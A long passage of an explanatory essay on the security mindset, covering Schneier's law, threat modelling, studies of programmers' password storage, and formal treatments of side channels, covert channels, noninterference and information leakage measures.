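Schneier had earlier given a blunter version of Felten's warning about cleverness, writing that anyone from a beginner to a leading cryptographer can devise an algorithm they can't break themselves. Wiktionary's *Schneier's law* dates the remark to 1998 and the name to a 2004 speech by the writer Cory Doctorow, who extended it from algorithms to any security system. In *"Schneier's Law"*, a blog post about the name, Schneier says he was not the first to make the point. The historian David Kahn had written that many intelligent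 people believed they could invent an unbreakable cipher if they tried, and Charles Babbage had remarked on the same belief in 1864.

Read literally, the law says only that such designs exist. Its practical force comes from what it implies about evidence. Suppose a designer has attacked her own system and failed to break it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the system is secure change as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{no break}\mid\text{secure})}{P(\text{no break}\mid\text{flawed})}.$$

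The numerator is 1. If the designer would overlook a flaw 95 percent of the time, because the misunderstanding that produced it also hides it from her, the ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Her failure to break the system is therefore almost no evidence that it is secure, since it raises even odds to only about 51 percent. If an outside team would overlook a flaw only 20 percent of the time, the ratio is 5, and the team's failure raises even odds to about 83 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why the same report, "we tried and couldn't break it", can be much stronger evidence from one source than from another.

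Schneier applied this to trust in a 2012 blog entry he tagged "security mindset", telling aspiring experts that people will trust a designer's systems only if she has made a name by breaking other people's. A record of successful attacks is evidence that she would notice a flaw in her own design. She can still miss one, since Schneier's law applies to the best cryptographers too. In 2016 Schneier wrote about serious flaws in the encryption of Apple's iMessage, though he described its designers as an experienced team with some of the best security engineers in the field.

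### Hazard studies and deliberate failure

Schneier wrote that thinking about how things can be made to fail isn't natural for engineers, and engineers objected. Within hours, Fred P commented on the essay that good engineering requires thinking about failures, intentional or not, and how to cope with them. Other readers cited *To Engineer Is Human*, Henry Petroski's book about the role of failure in design.

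Their best evidence is probably the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the chemical industry developed in the 1960s. A team goes through a plant's design section by section and states the design intent of each, such as that cooling water flows to a reactor at a certain rate. It then applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For "no flow", the team asks what could stop the water, what would happen to the reactor, and what would prevent or reveal the problem. The team therefore starts with what the designers intended and systematically supposes that it doesn't happen. A team using HAZOP would probably also find the ant farm's weakness, since "other than" would lead it to consider a tube arriving somewhere other than the buyer's house.

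Pat Cahalan, another commenter, answered that engineers mostly examine unintelligent failures, such as a flood that softens the soil under a building or lightning that strikes a power line, while security people examine failures that an intelligent opponent deliberately causes. A reader called markm, who had spent 17 years as a test engineer at an electronics plant, agreed. He described himself as professionally paranoid about equipment that breaks down by itself and users who press the wrong button, but not about sabotage.

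The two groups may list the same failure and still disagree about how likely it is. A commenter on Felten's post described a file format that marks the start and end of each attachment with a random string of 32 bytes. If the string also occurs inside the attachment, the program reading the file will stop too early. The commenter put the chance of that at 1 in 2<sup>192</sup>, which a programmer can reasonably ignore. But if the program writing the file makes the string from the machine's identifier, the time and a counter, someone who knows these can predict the string and plant it in an attachment, and the chance may rise to 1 in 100 or higher.

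An opponent also upsets the way engineers combine safeguards. Suppose that a boiler's relief valve and its alarm each fail once in a thousand emergencies. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{valve fails}) \times P(\text{alarm fails}\mid\text{valve fails}).$$

If the failures are independent, the second factor is also one in a thousand, and both safeguards fail together once in a million emergencies. If someone can switch off both, the second factor becomes 1. A commenter who called himself Albatross recalled such a case from his work at a firm that controlled the heating of public buildings through a computer with a dial-up modem and no password. He told his boss that a caller could disable the alarms on a school boiler, shut the pressure valves and start it. His boss had the modem kept off only after the film *WarGames* came out.

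One of Felten's readers, Richard, doubted that any of this is special to security. When he has to guarantee a system's integrity, he models its failures as deliberate attacks, even when there is no attacker, because he finds that this works best. He added that, after a few billion events, chance produces failures harder to foresee than any human adversary's attacks. Engineers can work this way, and a HAZOP team is free to list sabotage as a cause. Schneier's contrast is therefore too sharp as a description of engineers. It better describes the difference between asking how a part might break and asking who might want to break it, because a team that asks only the first question will estimate a very different probability of failure from a team that asks the second. Cahalan thought the engineer was often the better one to listen to, since natural failures can be orders of magnitude more likely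 than malicious ones.

### Percival's case for mathematics

Colin Percival, a programmer with a doctorate and mathematical training, agreed with Schneier about the mindset but denied that it is specific to security. In *Security is Mathematics* (2008), he argued that all mathematicians have it and that universities have taught it for centuries. His example is an analysis course he took in 1995, in which the average mark on the first mid-term was 29 percent. The exam consisted entirely of proofs, and a proof that overlooks one case or makes one unwarranted assumption is wrong, even if its conclusion is true.

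Percival connects this to security by considering which bugs attackers use. Bugs that people run into every day get fixed. Those that remain involve rare events, such as an exceptionally large input, a corrupted file, or a connection that closes at exactly the wrong moment, and a mathematician has learned to look for these. When Percival writes security-critical code, he works out in his head how he would prove it correct. The Okta flaw supports his view, because anyone trying to prove that the stored record depended on the password would have had to consider long usernames.

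Henning Makholm, a reader of Schneier's essay, thought that Percival had picked the wrong part of mathematics. Rigour is needed to check a proof, but finding one often takes an adversary's imagination. A mathematician guesses that conditions *A*, *B* and *C* guarantee a result *R*, then tries to satisfy all three without getting *R*. A counterexample shows which condition is missing. If she finds none and can convince herself that her search was exhaustive, the search becomes the first draft of a proof.

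A puzzle that Schneier posted in 2013 tests both versions. Alice and Bob own the same telephone directory. To encrypt each letter of a message, Alice writes down the number of someone whose surname begins with it. Decrypting is slow because Bob has to search the whole book for each number. A mathematics teacher had used this for fifteen years as an example of a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo. The teacher, who is shy, had never thought of another way to decrypt the message until an eighth-grade pupil said he would just ring the numbers and ask people their last names.

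When the teacher presented the puzzle, she stated the condition that nobody can look up a name from a number, but it took somebody thinking about telephones to see that it was false. The proof about the Needham–Schroeder protocol had a similar weakness, since it explicitly excluded dishonest participants. In 2016, Schneier made the general point that mathematics "has no agency" and that cryptography protects nobody until people put it into software that runs on hardware, on a network, with users. Attackers usually find it far easier to go around the mathematics than to break it. Percival's training is excellent preparation for finding a case that a proof left out, but it helps much less with an attack that the model cannot represent.

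### Shostack's objection to "think like an attacker"

Schneier closed his essay by encouraging everyone to look at the world from an attacker's perspective. Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, considers "think like an attacker" poor advice for people who don't know what attackers know. A developer who has never broken into anything can only imagine the attacks she would try herself, and she has probably blocked those already. A job advertisement that Schneier quoted in 2009 lends Shostack some support. A contractor recruiting for the US Department of Homeland Security wanted someone who could "think like the bad guy", and also required applicants to understand hackers' tools and tactics and to analyse internet traffic.

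Shostack prefers structured threat modelling. Developers draw a diagram of the system and the data that passes between its parts, then check it against a list of things that can go wrong. Microsoft's well-known STRIDE list covers spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Developers don't have to feel like criminals to find problems this way. If they check the ant farm's order card for spoofing, they will immediately consider that the person who filled it in may not be the person at that address.

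How much this weakens Schneier's advice depends on the system. His own examples require only common adult knowledge about post, paint and asking politely for a car, and the pupil with the directory needed only to know what a telephone is for. But the right attitude would not have been enough to find Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol without an understanding of how such protocols work. For systems like that, Shostack seems to be right, and a list compiled by experienced people is a better starting point than an exhortation to adopt the security mindset.

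A list can still miss threats, though, because developers apply it only to what they have drawn. The companies that used donotreply.com thought of the address as a way of saying that nobody was there. They would have had no reason to include the domain's owner in a diagram of their systems, so the "information disclosure" entry would have prompted them to check the connections they had drawn but not the one to that owner.

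## Whether the security mindset is one skill and can be taught

A checklist helps only if someone notices what is missing from the diagram, and it isn't clear that this ability can be taught. In 2012, Schneier told aspiring experts that he wasn't sure anyone could teach the security mindset, but he was certain that people could encourage it. Yudkowsky goes further and treats the deeper half of the mindset, guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions, as a rare talent.

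Neither Schneier nor Yudkowsky offers data. Schneier speaks from experience, and Yudkowsky argues through invented characters in the 2017 MIRI dialogue. Schneier also calls computer security a practitioner's art, which people learn by configuring, designing and breaking systems. If practice helps, at least part of the ability can be learned. If the mindset is several skills rather than one, a course might teach some of them and not others.

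### One attitude or several

Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having the mindset. They looked for recurring themes in the answers and concluded that the mindset has three connected aspects:

- *Monitoring* is watching for anomalies that might matter for security.
- *Investigating* is examining an anomaly more deeply to find out whether there is a flaw behind it.
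- *Evaluating* is judging how much the flaw matters in a larger context.

A login page can reveal who has an account if its error messages differ for registered and unregistered users. Someone who is monitoring notices the difference and investigates by working out what a stranger could learn from it. The evaluation depends on the website, since a list of account holders is much more damaging to a clinic's patients than to a newspaper's readers.

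Schneier excluded that last sort of judgement from the mindset as domain expertise, whereas Schoenmakers and colleagues include it. They also report that the three aspects develop in different ways, so whether the mindset can be taught probably depends on the aspect. Evaluation, for example, requires knowledge of a particular business and its risks, which people usually learn at work.

The professionals mostly spoke well of the mindset but also described pressure on their mental health, tension at work and harm to their personal relationships. Schoenmakers and colleagues note that earlier writing on the subject had not mentioned these problems. A course that taught students to notice weaknesses everywhere might give them some of the same problems.

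The interviews are a good source of hypotheses about the mindset but a poor test of them. The researchers recruited people who recognized themselves in a short description drawn from the existing literature, so it isn't surprising that their answers resembled it. The study had no comparison group, such as accountants or ordinary programmers, who might also monitor, investigate and evaluate. Its conclusions also rest on people's accounts of their own thinking rather than on how well they found flaws.

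In *Against Mindset*, a paper for the 2018 New Security Paradigms Workshop, Arne Padmos argues that there is little evidence for a single attitude that lets people think like an attacker. He instead proposes several attitudes, each linked to a role in developing and running a system, and uses them to plan a curriculum. On this view, the person who designs a login, the person who attacks it before release and the person who monitors it afterwards might each need a different outlook. However, his proposal is a framework, and the weak evidence for a single attitude doesn't show that there are several.

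Research on security teams gives Padmos some indirect support. According to the review *Human Factors in the Cybersecurity of Autonomous Vehicles*, the best-performing teams have members who specialize in particular roles. *The Future Cybersecurity Workforce* says small businesses are looking desperately for a "renaissance man" who doesn't exist, because the work requires such a wide range of skills. However, specialists can share an outlook, just as surgeons and anaesthetists do different jobs but have some medical training in common.

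The magician James Randi attributed the skill to specific knowledge, in remarks that Schneier posted as an account of the same mindset. Magicians know how to lead an audience to a false conclusion. Scientists are trained to observe and reason, but Randi thought they could be poor judges of deliberate deception because their training doesn't prepare them for it. If he is right, someone very good at spotting conjuring tricks may be no better than anyone else at finding a flaw in a login.

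Researchers could test whether the security mindset is one general skill by giving each person in a large group several kinds of task, such as finding a flaw in a protocol, a loophole in a refund policy and a trick in a staged experiment. If it is one skill, people who do well on one task should tend to do well on the others, even after researchers control for general intelligence and technical knowledge. Neither the interviews nor Padmos's framework includes such a comparison.

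### Courses that practise looking for weaknesses

The student with the car took Tadayoshi Kohno's course at the University of Washington. Kohno tried to teach the mindset by having his students write security reviews of everyday things. The exercise suits the aim because the students had to find the weakness themselves, not just analyse one from a textbook. The story of the car dealer shows that at least one of them could do this.

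The story doesn't show that she learned to think this way from Kohno. She might have done so before she enrolled, and the story spread widely because it was a good one. To measure the effect of the course, Kohno would have needed to test students before and after it, preferably alongside similar students who hadn't taken it.

Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset*, a course assignment based on Schneier's writing, has the same limitation. Students post one observation in a shared chat channel before the mid-term break and another before the end of term, each worth three points. A sentence or two is usually enough, and the instructions encourage students to share unspectacular ideas as well as devious ones. This seems a sensible way to encourage a habit, but students are graded only on whether they post.

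In 2012, Schneier described an exercise from a government course on cyberwarfare. With little warning, the two professors teaching it told their students to write the first 100 digits of pi from memory. When the students protested, the professors explained that they expected everybody to cheat. Students could work together and use any method they liked, but they would fail if caught.

All 20 students cheated without getting caught. One used his knowledge of Mandarin to disguise the answers, and another made a slide show in which the digits appeared between two black slides, so he could hide them with one keystroke. Several put slips of paper under their keyboards. One student noticed that the professors weren't handing out an official answer sheet, so he wrote the digits on a blank page beforehand and handed that in. Another memorized ten digits and invented the other ninety, correctly assuming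 that nobody would check them all.

The last two students attacked the exam the way Schneier recommends, by finding something the professors had taken for granted. But the professors had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether students from other courses would have done as well. The perfect record also depends on how closely the professors watched, and they evidently didn't check the answers very carefully. The professors claimed that students remember such exercises and learn from them how to evaluate a system, but the exam tested neither claim.

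It also left out an important part of the skill, which is noticing without being prompted that a system could be attacked. The professors told the students that there was a system to defeat and that they should do so, whereas a programmer building a login usually has to think of attacks unprompted.

*Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games* (Švábenský and Cermak, 2018) describes two courses in which undergraduates at Masaryk University learned methods of attack and defence by building games for other students to play. The games ran in a cyber range, a network set aside for practising attacks. Over three semesters, the students reported gaining a deep understanding of the subject, and the peers who played the games gave them overwhelmingly positive ratings. These results are encouraging about the students' satisfaction and the quality of the games, but they don't establish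 that the students became better at finding weaknesses in unfamiliar systems.

A more demanding test would give people an ordinary task without mentioning security and see whether they consider it. Researchers at the University of Bonn have run such a test, but to study how programmers store passwords, not to evaluate a course.

### Programmers with and without an instruction

A website should store only a hash of each password, in case someone steals the password file. A good scheme uses a deliberately slow hash function, such as bcrypt, so that an attacker can't test guesses quickly. It also adds a *salt*, a random value for each user, so that two people with the same password have different hashes.

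In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to imagine they were building a social network for their university. Each had up to a working day to write the code that registers new users. The researchers told ten students to store the passwords securely and told the other ten that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use. Half of each group worked with Spring, a set of tools that includes ready-made functions for storing passwords, and the other half worked with tools without them.

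The researchers scored each solution out of seven and counted six points as secure, because that matched industry best practice. All ten students without the instruction stored the passwords in plain text and scored zero. Of the ten with the instruction, seven at least hashed the passwords, and four reached six points.

Ignorance doesn't explain the zeros very well. In interviews afterwards, six of the ten students who hadn't received the instruction showed a deeper understanding of hashing, including all five who had the ready-made functions. Most said the task hadn't asked for security. One student realized what he had missed only when he began the closing questionnaire, which had questions about storing passwords. In an earlier trial of the experiment, some students who read those questions went back and added the protection.

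Students who knew more also did not always score higher. One student who had received the instruction couldn't correctly explain hashing or salting, but he used Spring's function and scored six. Another could explain both, but he chose MD5, an outdated hash function, because he had used it before, and he scored one.

These were students from a single university who knew they were in a study and had no real users to protect. The cover story may also have led some of them to concentrate on the tools. In this study and a second one with another 20 students, none of the 20 who lacked the instruction stored passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 who had it achieved some security. Of the 28 who achieved none, 15 said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer, though this may have been an excuse.

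To find out, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up company and hired freelance programmers online. They offered each freelancer either €100 or €200 to finish the registration code for a sports photo-sharing website, and again asked only some of them for secure storage. Forty-three delivered working code, and the analysis below leaves out one who suspected that the job was a study.

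The results resembled those from the students. In their first submissions, 13 of 21 freelancers with the instruction hashed the passwords, compared with 4 of 21 without it. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests). Unprompted, 4 of 22 freelancers and 0 of 20 students thought of security, but the researchers found that this gap could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that professionals are better than students.

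But "hashed" is a generous standard, since it includes MD5 without a salt. It helps to separate two things that have to happen before a programmer stores passwords well:

$$P(\text{good storage}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{good storage}\mid\text{tries}).$$

The freelancers' first submissions allow a rough estimate of both factors:

| First submission | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
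| Freelancers | 21 | 21 |
| Tried to protect the passwords | 18 | 7 |
| Hashed them | 13 | 4 |
| Scored six points out of seven | 5 | 2 |

The instruction raised the share who tried from 33 to 86 percent. Among those who tried, the share who reached six points was about the same, 5 of 18 with the instruction and 2 of 7 without it. The groups are too small to establish that the two rates are equal, and the seven who tried without being asked may have been unusually interested in security. Still, the figures suggest that the instruction led more people to attempt the task but did little to improve their performance.

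In the experiments, many programmers left passwords in plain text because nobody had asked for anything else, and many of those who tried to protect the passwords didn't know how to do it well. Eight freelancers eventually used Base64, which only rewrites data in a different alphabet, so anyone can reverse it. One of them said it was "very tough to decrypt."

Freelancers could refuse the job, which weakens the comparison between the two groups. At €100, 11 of 31 accepted when the offer mentioned security, compared with 12 of 18 when it didn't. Those who accepted the offer that mentioned security may have been more confident that they could do the work, which would exaggerate the effect of the instruction.

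A later step in the experiment avoids this problem by comparing people with themselves. When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked whether he could store them securely. They made this request to 15 freelancers who had not received the original instruction, including the one who suspected a study. Eleven of them then hashed the passwords, so most had been able to provide at least some protection from the start. Only three of the 15 reached six points.

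A third explanation is that people knew about the risk but didn't think dealing with it was their job or worth their time. One student who had received the instruction said he was lazy. Another, who hadn't, said he would have thought of something for a security company, "because they would have minded." A freelancer asked for an extra €20 to add the protection. Real websites show a similar pattern. Naiakshina and colleagues cite Bonneau and Preibusch's survey of 150 sites, which found appropriate password security on sites that stored payment details and the worst practices on content sites that had little to lose. In the freelance experiment, the higher fee had no significant effect on security, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

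Ryan, Roedig and Stol suggest that researchers should stop treating developers as interchangeable. They single out two factors, a developer's personal interest in security and the support she gets from her surroundings. An employer can change the support more easily than the interest. In an experiment by Gorski and colleagues, which Naiakshina and colleagues summarize, a programming tool displayed a security warning with advice when participants used it unsafely, so they didn't have to spot the problem themselves. Of those who saw the warning, 73 percent improved their insecure code.

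Such help works for a problem that somebody has already solved. Hashing is an example of the deeper half of Yudkowsky's security mindset, since it doesn't depend on the assumption that nobody will read the password file. But the student who couldn't explain hashing got this benefit from Spring without questioning any assumption himself, and in both student studies everyone who reached a secure solution had copied code. None of these programmers had to discover a false assumption that no one had written about. The password experiments therefore count against the idea that secure software always requires a rare talent, but they don't show whether finding a new kind of flaw requires one.

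## Whether an attacker can reach it and whether it can leak

To find flaws that nobody has listed, a programmer needs questions that apply to unfamiliar systems. The obvious one, the *reach question*, is whether an attacker can get to a component, file or state that the owner meant to keep her away from. Designers use passwords, locks and file permissions to prevent this. The *leak question* is whether anything the attacker can observe varies with a secret. She can observe the system's output, and may also be able to observe how long it takes, how large its messages are and which errors it reports.

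A reader of Felten's post on the CITP blog gave an example of a system that can leak information about files an attacker can't reach. Suppose a computer refuses access to private files, and its owner also wants to hide which private files exist. If the computer rejects a request for a missing file slightly faster than a request for a private one, a user can time the refusals and work out which files exist without opening any of them.

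Both questions have an exact form. Write *s* for the secret. Let run(*a*, *c*, *s*) be the sequence of states the system goes through when the adversary does *a* in circumstances *c*, and let obs(*a*, *c*, *s*) be everything she can observe of it. If *F* is the set of forbidden states, the questions ask whether these statements are true:

$$\text{Reach:}\quad \exists\, a, c, s:\ \text{run}(a,c,s)\ \text{enters}\ F$$

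$$\text{Leak:}\quad \exists\, a, c, s, s':\ \text{obs}(a,c,s) \neq \text{obs}(a,c,s')$$

A single run that enters *F* shows that an attacker can reach it. To show a leak, we have to compare two runs in which the adversary does the same things and only the secret differs. For example, a user learns nothing about the secret from a refusal that takes five milliseconds unless she knows that it would take three if the secret were different.

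### The TENEX password flaw

Lampson (1983), in *Hints for Computer System Design*, describes a flaw in TENEX, an early time-sharing operating system, that let a user discover a password she couldn't read. TENEX divided memory into blocks called pages, and a program could use only the pages assigned to it. The flaw came from four features that Lampson calls innocent-looking:

1. If a program referred to an unassigned page, TENEX reported a fault to that program.
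2. TENEX did the same if the reference happened during a system call, which is a request for the operating system to do something on the program's behalf.
3. A program passed a long argument, such as a string of characters, by giving its address, so TENEX read the string from the program's own memory.
4. A system call named CONNECT gave access to another directory in exchange for its password. If the password was wrong, the call failed after three seconds, to prevent guessing at high speed.

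CONNECT compared the guess with the real password one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch. An attacker could therefore place her guess so that its first character was the last one on an assigned page and the next page was unassigned. If the first character was wrong, CONNECT never looked at the second. If it was right, CONNECT went on to the second character and ran into the unassigned page, and TENEX reported the fault. She then moved the guess along by one place and worked on the second character in the same way. If the password were FOX, she would see the following:

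| End of the assigned page | What CONNECT does | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finds a mismatch and stops | "Bad password" after three seconds |
| F | Finds a match and tries to read the next page | A page fault |
| FA | Matches F, then finds a mismatch and stops | "Bad password" after three seconds |
| FO | Matches both and tries to read the next page | A page fault |

TENEX used 7-bit characters, of which there are 128. Guessing a whole password of *n* characters takes about 128<sup>*n*</sup>/2 tries on average. The page trick takes about 64 tries for each character, or 64*n* altogether. For eight characters, the comparison is

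$$\frac{128^8}{2} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{16} \qquad\text{against}\qquad 64 \times 8 = 512.$$

At three seconds a try, the attacker would need more than three billion years to guess whole passwords, but only about 26 minutes with the trick.

The system enforced its access rules throughout the attack. The attacker never read the stored password, the delay followed every wrong guess, and the attacker entered the directory only once they had the right password. Someone who checked only whether a user could read the password or bypass CONNECT would have found nothing wrong.

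Lampson attributes the oversight to the complexity of the interface. The designers thought CONNECT either succeeded or reported a bad password, but it could also report a reference to an unassigned page. That report looks like one of Felten's harmless failures, because reporting an error in a program's own memory to that program seems to reveal nothing. The three-second delay, a sensible defence against the attack the designers had imagined, did nothing to stop this one.

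They could have removed the leak by copying the guess into the system's own memory before comparing it. Whether a fault occurred would then have depended only on where the attacker had put her guess. The comparison would still have taken slightly longer for each matching character, so a designer worried about precise timing would also have had to make CONNECT compare every character every time. Designers have to check for leaks separately in each thing an attacker can measure.

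### The confinement problem

The page fault during CONNECT is a *side channel*, an observable effect that reveals a secret as a by-product of normal operation. Ten years earlier, Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) had considered programs that leak on purpose. A customer wants to run somebody else's program, which Lampson calls a service, on confidential data. The program might be a tax calculator that uses his income. The customer can already stop it from reading his other files, but he also wants to stop it from passing his income to its owner. Lampson calls this the confinement problem.

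The customer has little chance of catching a leak afterwards. If the service calculates his tax wrongly, he can show the wrong answer when he asks for his money back. If it leaks his income, there will generally be no sign of it. Lampson lists ways in which this could happen and sorts them into three kinds of channel:

- *Storage channels* use anything the operating system stores that the service can change and its owner can later examine, such as a temporary file.
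- *Legitimate channels* are outputs the owner is supposed to receive. The service could encode data in the bill, for example. If the operating system allowed only 1,024 different amounts, each bill could carry up to 10 bits.
- *Covert channels* are not meant for communication at all. The service could alternate between heavy computing and heavy use of the disk, while another program measured how much the computer slowed down.

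Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly, for any path not meant for communication that a program inside the system deliberately uses to send information out. By that definition, one of Lampson's storage channels is also covert, and it shows how little access a leak requires. It works if the operating system stops anyone from writing to a file while somebody else is reading it. The service opens a certain file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. Its owner's program tries to open the same file for writing and interprets an error as a 1 and success as a 0. Two more files act as clocks, so that neither program moves on before the other is ready. The service needs permission only to read these files, so an auditor who checked whether it could write to anything its owner could read would correctly find that it couldn't, even though it can still leak information.

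The lock in this example works exactly as its designers intended, so testing whether it works would not reveal the problem. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* likewise describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of a system's trusted software working properly.

Lampson first considers total isolation, which bars a confined program from calling any other program. This would work but is impractical, since even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak. He instead proposes letting the customer determine everything the service puts into legitimate and covert channels. The customer could calculate the bill in advance from a published price list. The operating system would then hold the service to a fixed pattern of activity, slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses where needed. A customer who finds this too expensive can accept some leakage and limit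 the channel's capacity.

According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. He considered giving each program a virtual clock that depended only on that program's activity. It was unclear whether this could work, because users also have a sense of time outside the system.

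A more basic difficulty is that someone has to find the channels before blocking them. Lampson thought there was probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He treated his own examples as a sufficient list for the sake of argument, because they covered everything he could think of.

### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition of security based on whether users can influence one another, rather than on a list of mechanisms. As Rushby (1992) puts it in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, one group of users is *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first group does can influence what the second group later sees. Most earlier definitions described rules for access. Rushby objects that such definitions offer no guidance where the access mechanism is inadequate, and that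 perverse systems can satisfy the letter of the rules while being obviously insecure.

The formal version treats the computer as a machine that moves from state to state as users perform actions, and that returns an output for each action. Let α be a sequence of actions and let *a* be one further action. Write test(α, *a*) for the output of *a* after the machine has processed α, and dom(*a*) for the group whose member performs *a*. Finally, let purge(α, *u*) be what remains of α after deleting every action by a group that must not interfere with *u*. The system is secure if, for every α and *a*,

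$$\text{test}(\alpha, a) = \text{test}\big(\text{purge}(\alpha, \text{dom}(a)),\ a\big).$$

In other words, whatever a user tries, she gets the same answer as if the people with secrets had never used the machine. Lampson's file lock fails this test. Let α consist of the service opening the file, and let *a* be the file owner's attempt to write to it. The output of *a* is an error, but if we delete the service's action, the attempt succeeds.

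Nobody could check the equation by trying every sequence of actions, because there are infinitely many. Goguen and Meseguer therefore proved what they called an unwinding theorem, which replaces the sequences with conditions on single steps. The verifier first groups together the states that look the same to a given user, and then proves three things:

1. In any two states that look the same to the user, each of her actions produces the same output.
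2. If the same action occurs in two states that look the same to her, the resulting states also look the same to her.
3. An action by someone who must not interfere with her never changes how the state looks to her.

It follows by induction that the secret actions make no visible difference, however many of them there are.

Noninterference is too strict for many useful systems. An encryption device, for example, takes in secret messages and sends out encrypted ones, so its secret input affects what outsiders see. Rushby handles this with a policy that lets information pass from the secret side to the public side only through named components. One component encrypts the body of each message, and another passes on the header, which the network must be able to read. The policy does not ensure that these two components work correctly.

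A password check also has to reveal something, since anyone who submits a guess finds out whether it is right. The realistic requirement for CONNECT is that a wrong guess reveal nothing more. For a guess *g*, this means

$$\text{obs}(g, s) = \text{obs}(g, s') \quad\text{for all passwords } s, s' \neq g.$$

TENEX violated this weaker condition too. When a guess's first letter, F, was the last character on a page, an attacker saw different behavior if the password was FOX than if it was BOX, even though the guess was wrong in both cases.

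### Why a leak needs two runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) generalizes the difference between the two questions. It models a system as a set *T* of *traces*, where a trace is the full sequence of states in one run. A *trace property* is a set *P* of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in *P* (*T* ⊆ *P*). Access control is a trace property. It requires each operation in a run to be consistent with the rights of the user who requested it, so an auditor can judge each run separately.

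A *hyperproperty* is a set **H** of acceptable systems, and a system with trace set *T* satisfies it if *T* ∈ **H**. A hyperproperty can therefore depend on how a system's traces compare with each other. Noninterference requires this comparison because whether one trace is acceptable depends on whether the system can also produce another.

Three tiny programs show why no inspection of single runs would do. Each holds a secret bit and prints one bit. The first always prints 0, the second always prints 1, and the third prints the secret. Writing each run as (secret, output), the programs have these runs:

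| Program | Runs | Leaks? |
|---|---|---|
| Print 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0) | No |
| Print 1 | (0, 1), (1, 1) | No |
| Print the secret | (0, 0), (1, 1) | Yes |

The leak shows only when the leaky program's two runs are compared, because each run also occurs in a program that leaks nothing. A test that checks one run at a time and accepts the two secure programs has to accept all four possible runs, so it also has to accept the leaky program.

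Clarkson and Schneider report that all the information-flow policies they investigated were hyperproperties and not trace properties. They do not claim that this is true of all such policies, because there is no universally accepted definition of an information-flow policy.

### Correct programs that leak

The same distinction explains how a program can meet its functional specification and still leak a secret. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that holds a secret bit *h* and may output any of 0, 1 or *h*. An outsider who sees a 0 can't deduce that *h* is 0, because the system can output either 0 or 1 whatever the value of *h*.

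Suppose a specification permits a program to output 0, 1 or the secret *h*, and a programmer writes code that always outputs *h*. Programmers routinely settle choices that a specification leaves open, a process called *refinement*. A proof of functional correctness would succeed because the specification allows *h*, but the program prints the secret every time.

Refinement never breaks a trace property, because removing some of a system's runs can't introduce an unacceptable one. But it can break a hyperproperty by removing runs that kept the others from revealing a secret. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* took up this problem, since it means a developer can refine a secure system into an insecure one, perhaps through a choice that looks unimportant. For example, if a specification says that the last few bytes of a message are padding and can have any value, a program that fills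 them with leftover data from memory meets the specification, even if that data includes a password.

One solution is to require *observational determinism*, meaning that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start must continue to look the same. Refinement preserves this property, because removing runs can't create a pair that differs. The original one-bit system fails this requirement, since two of its runs could print different bits. The drawback is that the requirement also rules out some harmless variation, such as a scheduler that runs jobs in an unpredictable order for reasons unrelated to any secret.

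### Leakage in bits

Since a password check must reveal something, it helps to measure how much. Information theory measures uncertainty by *entropy*, the number of bits needed on average to encode the answer. A secret chosen uniformly from 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities has an entropy of *k* bits. Course slides from Aarhus University (2025) define leakage as the initial uncertainty about the secret minus the uncertainty that remains after the observation. With *S* for the secret, *O* for the observation and *H* for entropy, this is

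$$\text{leakage} = H(S) - H(S \mid O).$$

If the secret completely determines the observation, the leakage equals *H*(*O*), the entropy of the observation. A program with only two possible responses can therefore leak at most one bit each time it runs. Limiting the number of possible responses is one way to limit a channel's capacity, as Lampson suggested doing with the bill.

A random eight-character TENEX password has 56 bits of entropy. An ordinary guess at the whole password is right with probability 2<sup>−56</sup>, so the answer reveals about 8 × 10<sup>−16</sup> bits on average. The first guess with the page trick is right with probability 1/128, and its answer reveals

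$$\tfrac{1}{128}\log_2 128 + \tfrac{127}{128}\log_2 \tfrac{128}{127} \approx 0.066 \text{ bits}.$$

This is still a small fraction of a bit, but about 80 trillion times what the ordinary guess reveals. The attacker can also keep what she has learned about one character while she works on the next, so limiting the leakage per attempt gives little protection unless the number of attempts is also limited.

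Measuring leakage shows that the original one-bit system wasn't perfectly secure either. If it chooses between 0, 1 and *h* with equal probability, the output equals *h* two times in three, because the system prints *h* itself a third of the time and the constant equal to *h* another third. Someone who guesses that the output is the secret will be right two times in three instead of one in two. The secret doesn't affect which outputs are possible, but it does affect their probabilities, and the leakage is about 0.08 bits.

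Averages can also mislead. Consider two programs that hold a random 64-bit key. One prints the whole key with probability 1/8 and otherwise prints nothing. The other always prints the first eight bits. Both leak eight bits on average, but the first is far more dangerous if the attacker gets only one chance to guess the key. Another measure therefore starts from *vulnerability*, the probability that the best possible guess is right, which slides from Boston University write as

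$$V(S) = \max_s \Pr[S = s], \qquad H_{\min}(S) = \log_2 \frac{1}{V(S)}.$$

*H*<sub>min</sub> is called min-entropy, and the leakage is again the amount by which it falls when the attacker makes her observation. For the two programs, the measures give very different results:

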